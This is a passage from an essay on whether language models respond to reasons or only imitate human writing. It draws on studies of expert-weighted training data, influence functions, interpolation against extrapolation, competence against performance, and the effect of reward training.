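Voting fails when people share a misconception, but a model can still do well if it learns more from those who know better. Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*, studied this by inventing a large network of facts about fictional people and places. They gave simulated experts partial and partly false knowledge of the network, then trained language models on paragraphs the experts produced.

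When the experts' errors were independent, voting worked very well. Each of 100 experts knew the right answer to only one question in five, and the model answered more than 80% correctly. When errors are shared, it matters who writes about what. For two experts, *a* and *b*, a model that matches their combined output can beat both of them only if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(r_a-r_b)(g_a-g_b)\big]>0$$

Here *r* is how well an expert answers a question, *g* is the share of the texts on that question that the expert wrote, and the average is over all the test questions. The experts have to write more about the things they know more about. If allergists write most of the texts about almond allergies, a model can learn the truth about almond cake even though most people have it wrong. In the experiment, models came close to perfect accuracy when there were enough experts who mostly kept to their own subjects,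 even though each expert knew only 1% or 10% of the facts.

In these cases, at least one expert had the answer, but Abreu and colleagues also asked questions that none of the experts could answer. For example, one expert might know that Selma works at Finch's bakery, and another that Omar owns Finch's bakery, but neither can say who owns the place where Selma works. On questions like this, the model scored 34%, compared with 20% for a shortcut that relied on which names and relations tend to occur together. It scored above 60% when it wrote down the intermediate step, here the name of the bakery. Abreu and colleagues point out that writing down this step makes the question an easier kind of task, since some expert knew each step.

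A score of 34% is not impressive, but the model could not have reached it by copying answers, because there were none to copy. None of the experts, including those on Selma and the bakery, had combined the two facts behind the inference about Omar, so a defender of the origin version would have to credit the experts as a group. The defender can fairly point out that the model reached 34% after learning from 80,000 examples in which a single expert combined two facts. Its conclusions were new, but the experts had shown it how to draw conclusions of that kind.

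### Learning the answer or learning how to find it

We can also try to trace a real model's answers back to its training texts. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues did this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024) for two models from Cohere, one five times larger than the other. For each model, they compared 40 factual questions, such as how high the tallest mountain is, with 40 questions that required simple mathematics, such as (7 − 4) × 7.

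To find out exactly how much one document mattered, they would have had to train the model again without it. They had 5 million documents, so they estimated the effect of each one:

$$\mathcal{I}_f(x)=-\nabla_\theta f(\theta)^{T}\,H^{-1}\,\nabla_\theta L(x,\theta)$$

We can read this from right to left. Learning from document *x* shifts the model's weights *θ* in a direction that lowers the loss *L* on that document. *H* describes how steeply the loss on all the training data rises as the weights move, so *H*⁻¹ adjusts the size of the shift. The first term measures how much the shift changes *f*, the log-probability of the model's answer. A high score means the document made the answer more likely.

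The 500 most influential documents included the answer for 55% of the factual questions with the smaller model and 30% with the larger. For the mathematical questions, they included the answer only twice with the smaller model and never with the larger. The researchers found documents that contained the result of a step but had little influence for 13 of the 20 arithmetic questions, so the difference is not simply due to answers missing from the sample.

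The influential documents often showed how to solve the problem. One type of question asked for the slope of a line between two points, which is the difference in height divided by the horizontal distance. The 100 most influential documents included a formula or code for calculating slopes for all 20 of these questions with the larger model, and for 16 with the smaller. A document that was influential for one slope question also tended to be influential for the others, even when the numbers differed. The factual questions mostly showed no such pattern.

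The sample was a small part of the models' training data, so the models may have relied on rare documents outside it. Ruis and colleagues think this is unlikely, partly because the pattern mostly disappeared for control questions that looked similar but required no reasoning. Some of the pattern did come from how documents set out their steps. The study covered only simple mathematics, and the researchers describe their results as evidence, not proof.

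Still, the results count against the idea that models reason by looking up answers, but they fit the origin version quite well. People worked out how to find a slope and wrote it down, and the model applies their method to new numbers, much as a nurse follows the doctor's flow chart. A defender can reply that children learn to find slopes this way too.

The two sides may differ over whether the model grasps why the method works. Suppose a path climbs 300 feet over two miles. Someone who only knows the formula might divide 300 by 2 and report a slope of 150, steeper than any cliff that people could walk up. Someone who understands that a slope compares two lengths will convert the miles to feet first, and get about 0.03. (A vertical line, where the horizontal distance is zero and the formula fails, would be a poor test. One of the influential documents was a program that already made an exception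 for it.)

But a person can respond to a reason without this kind of understanding. Many adults cannot explain why long division works, yet their answers depend on the numbers in the right way, and they can tell you which digit made the difference. It is reasonable to ask for understanding when deciding how far to trust a model with unusual problems. But if responding to reasons required it, a lot of human arithmetic would not count.

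A model may also acquire some of its ability to follow procedures from material that contains no human arguments. *Procedural Pretraining* (2026) describes models that first learned from abstract, structured data without the meaningful content of ordinary text, and compares this to infants stacking blocks before they move on to more sophisticated reasoning. The early training improved what the models later learned from language, code and mathematics. This is only weak evidence against the view that models copy every such ability from human writers, because these models went on to learn from ordinary material as well.

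### How new does a case have to be?

If you know how long to bake a 400-gram loaf and a 600-gram loaf, you can estimate the time for 500 grams. This is *interpolation*, prediction for a case that resembles those you have learned from. For a five-kilogram loaf, you would have to *extrapolate*, or predict beyond the cases you have learned from. The more careful sceptics whom Millière and Buckner describe doubt that language models can extrapolate reliably.

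What makes two cases similar is obvious with loaves but not with sentences. The altered riddle about the surgeon has nearly the same wording as the original, but the facts that supported the original answer are gone. Two slope problems may require the same steps even though they share no numbers. If similarity means similar wording, the models failed at the riddle by interpolating and solved the slope problems by going beyond interpolation. If it means similarity in what makes an answer correct, the riddle was unfamiliar and the slope problems were familiar.

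The claim that a model "only interpolates" therefore explains little until the critic says which kind of similarity she means. If she means similar wording, her claim is a form of the proxy version, and the slopes are a problem for it. If she means similarity in the facts that bear on the answer, she has described something close to responding to reasons.

Researchers can settle this question in narrow cases by controlling what a model learns from. Millière and Buckner report a study of models trained only on text in which every verb stood next to its subject. The models still chose the right verb form in sentences where many words separated the two. A rule about neighbouring words and a rule about subjects both fitted the training text, and the models generalised according to the rule about subjects.

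We rarely know as much about commercial models, because their developers usually keep the training data secret. Researchers respond by writing new questions, but Grzankowski and colleagues ask how much these must differ from the training texts to count as new. In a *false belief task*, for example, Sally puts her keys in a drawer, someone moves them while she is out, and the question is where she will look. If the training texts contain this story, changing Sally's name to Maya hardly makes it a new problem, though changing the whole situation might. There is no agreed threshold, and Grzankowski and colleagues add that any threshold has to allow for how much people's performance depends on practice and on how a question is worded. Even human creativity relies heavily on reworking what others have done.

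Nobody has written down a solution to an unsolved problem in mathematics, so a correct proof cannot be a copy of an earlier one. Competition problems are less new, because whoever sets them knows a solution, but they may still be new to the competitors. Millière and Buckner report that the best models are increasingly good at advanced competition problems that require valid proofs.

A critic can say that each step of such a proof is a familiar human technique and that the model has only recombined them. That may well be true, as it is of most proofs by mathematicians, but it doesn't explain how the model chose those steps. There are far too many combinations to try them all, and most are useless for any given problem. The model may have responded to the features of this problem that make the steps work. Or it may have chosen them because problems with similar wording usually call for them,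 and been lucky that the wording was a good guide. We can't tell which from the finished proof, because it is valid in either case. A better test would be to change one condition of the problem so that a familiar technique no longer applies, and see whether the model stops using it.

### Exposure when they succeed, proof when they fail

Floridi and colleagues consider the objection that language models sometimes beat people at reasoning tests. They reply that a model may have been trained on many such problems, or found patterns in them that people miss. They compare the model to a student who has studied so many worked examples that she can match a new problem to one in the same format. If the format changes slightly, the model may fail where people would adapt. They also cite a study in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 often accepted fallacious arguments unless prompted to be critical. They conclude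 that occasional success does not prove real reasoning, and is often a sign that a model is fitted too closely to common patterns.

Any of this could be true of a particular success, but they do not show that it is. There is a risk of treating every success as the result of exposure and every failure as proof that the model cannot reason, in which case no result could ever count in the model's favour. Probability theory rules this out. Let *R* be the claim that a model responds to reasons in some area, *S* its success on a test, and *F* its failure. Then

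$$P(R)=P(R\mid S)\,P(S)+P(R\mid F)\,P(F)$$

A critic's confidence in *R* before the test has to equal the average of the confidence she would have after each possible result, weighted by how likely she thinks each result is. So if failure would lower her confidence, success has to raise it.

The equation also shows when she has good reason to be unimpressed by a success. Suppose her confidence in *R* is 0.5. The test is a well-known exam, and she thinks the model is 95% likely to pass because it has probably seen the questions. If failure would lower her confidence to 0.2, success should raise it only to about 0.52. Now suppose the test is new and she gives the model a 25% chance of passing. If failure would lower her confidence to 0.4, success should raise it to 0.8. She can't then dismiss that success unless she finds new evidence that the model had seen the questions.

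Floridi and colleagues do make a testable prediction, which is that models will do badly when the format changes. Millière and Buckner call the evidence mixed. Trivial changes to a problem have made some models' performance collapse, while the best models match people on many tests of logic and analogy.

Interpreting a model's failures takes as much care as interpreting its successes. Grzankowski and colleagues describe a student who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on other teachers' tests. The tutor would reasonably start to doubt that she understands arithmetic. They accept this kind of argument in principle, but warn that it works only if no explanation on which she does understand arithmetic fits her results equally well.

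Language models became notorious for miscounting the letter "r" in "strawberry". A model may receive that word as three tokens, "str", "aw" and "berry", so it has no direct access to the letters. Grzankowski and colleagues compare this to a problem with perception rather than thought. Psychologists similarly distinguish *competence*, the underlying ability, from *performance*, what someone does on a particular occasion. For example, a tired accountant may make a mistake in a sum but still know how to add.

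Such excuses ought to be testable as well, because a defender who could always find some obstacle to blame would be making the critic's mistake in reverse. If tokens are the problem, a model should count correctly when someone types the word with a space between the letters. If it still miscounts, the excuse fails.

Grzankowski and colleagues also point out that people can have an ability and still fail in systematic ways when they use it. After studying a list of words such as "bed", "tired" and "dream", many people confidently remember seeing "sleep", which was not there. This shows that human memory works partly by association, not that people cannot remember lists. Models' errors can be very similar to ours. Millière and Buckner report that models tend to be least confident on the reasoning problems that people take longest to answer.

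The biases that models share with us don't show whether they reason or merely reflect human writing, because a system that merely reflected it would also be expected to reflect human mistakes. But few writers miscount the letters in "strawberry", so a model that does probably did not copy the error from them.

It is also unclear which human traits we should look for in a model. Grzankowski and colleagues note that people usually feel uncomfortable when they meet evidence against something they believe. If that discomfort is part of what belief is, a model without feelings has no beliefs, however well it handles evidence. But if discomfort only accompanies belief in people, we can't tell from its absence whether a model has beliefs. Similarly, a critic who finds that a model reaches a sound conclusion in an unfamiliar way has to explain why only the familiar way counts as responding to reasons.

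The failures remain despite these cautions. When a model said that a dead woman was about to operate on her son, it was not responding to the statement that she had died. But to show that models never respond to such statements, a critic would have to rule out the more benign explanations and still find failures across a wide range of cases.

### What rewards leave unsettled

The most impressive recent results come from reasoning models. As Millière and Buckner explain, writing out intermediate steps lets these models solve problems that would otherwise take more steps than the network can perform at once. But developers have also rewarded these models for correct answers, so their success doesn't show what imitation alone would have achieved. A critic who claims only that imitating people does not produce a response to reasons can accept all these results. But her objection then doesn't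 apply to current chatbots unless she also argues that adding rewards doesn't produce one either.

The experiments that isolate imitation are more modest. The chess models and the models that learned about fictional bakeries received no rewards for correct answers. Ruis and colleagues measured only the influence of pretraining documents. The models that wrote the answers had also learned from chosen examples, but that is still a form of imitation.

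Comparing base models with chat models on *TruthfulQA* suggests that later training helps models avoid repeating popular myths, but it does not show which part of that training helped. Developers may have given the models better examples to imitate, or rewarded them for answers that raters believed to be true.

A critic may reply that rewards only select among habits picked up from human text. Ruis and colleagues cite research in which training on chosen examples mainly strengthened existing abilities, though that differs from training by reward. Researchers could test the critic's claim by giving a base model hundreds of attempts at a problem that the version trained with rewards solves easily. If the base model occasionally finds a solution, the rewards may only have made a rare success common. If it never does, the rewarded version has probably learned something that imitation did not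 teach it. Even in the first case, the critic would still have to explain how a model trained only to imitate found a solution that no one had written down.
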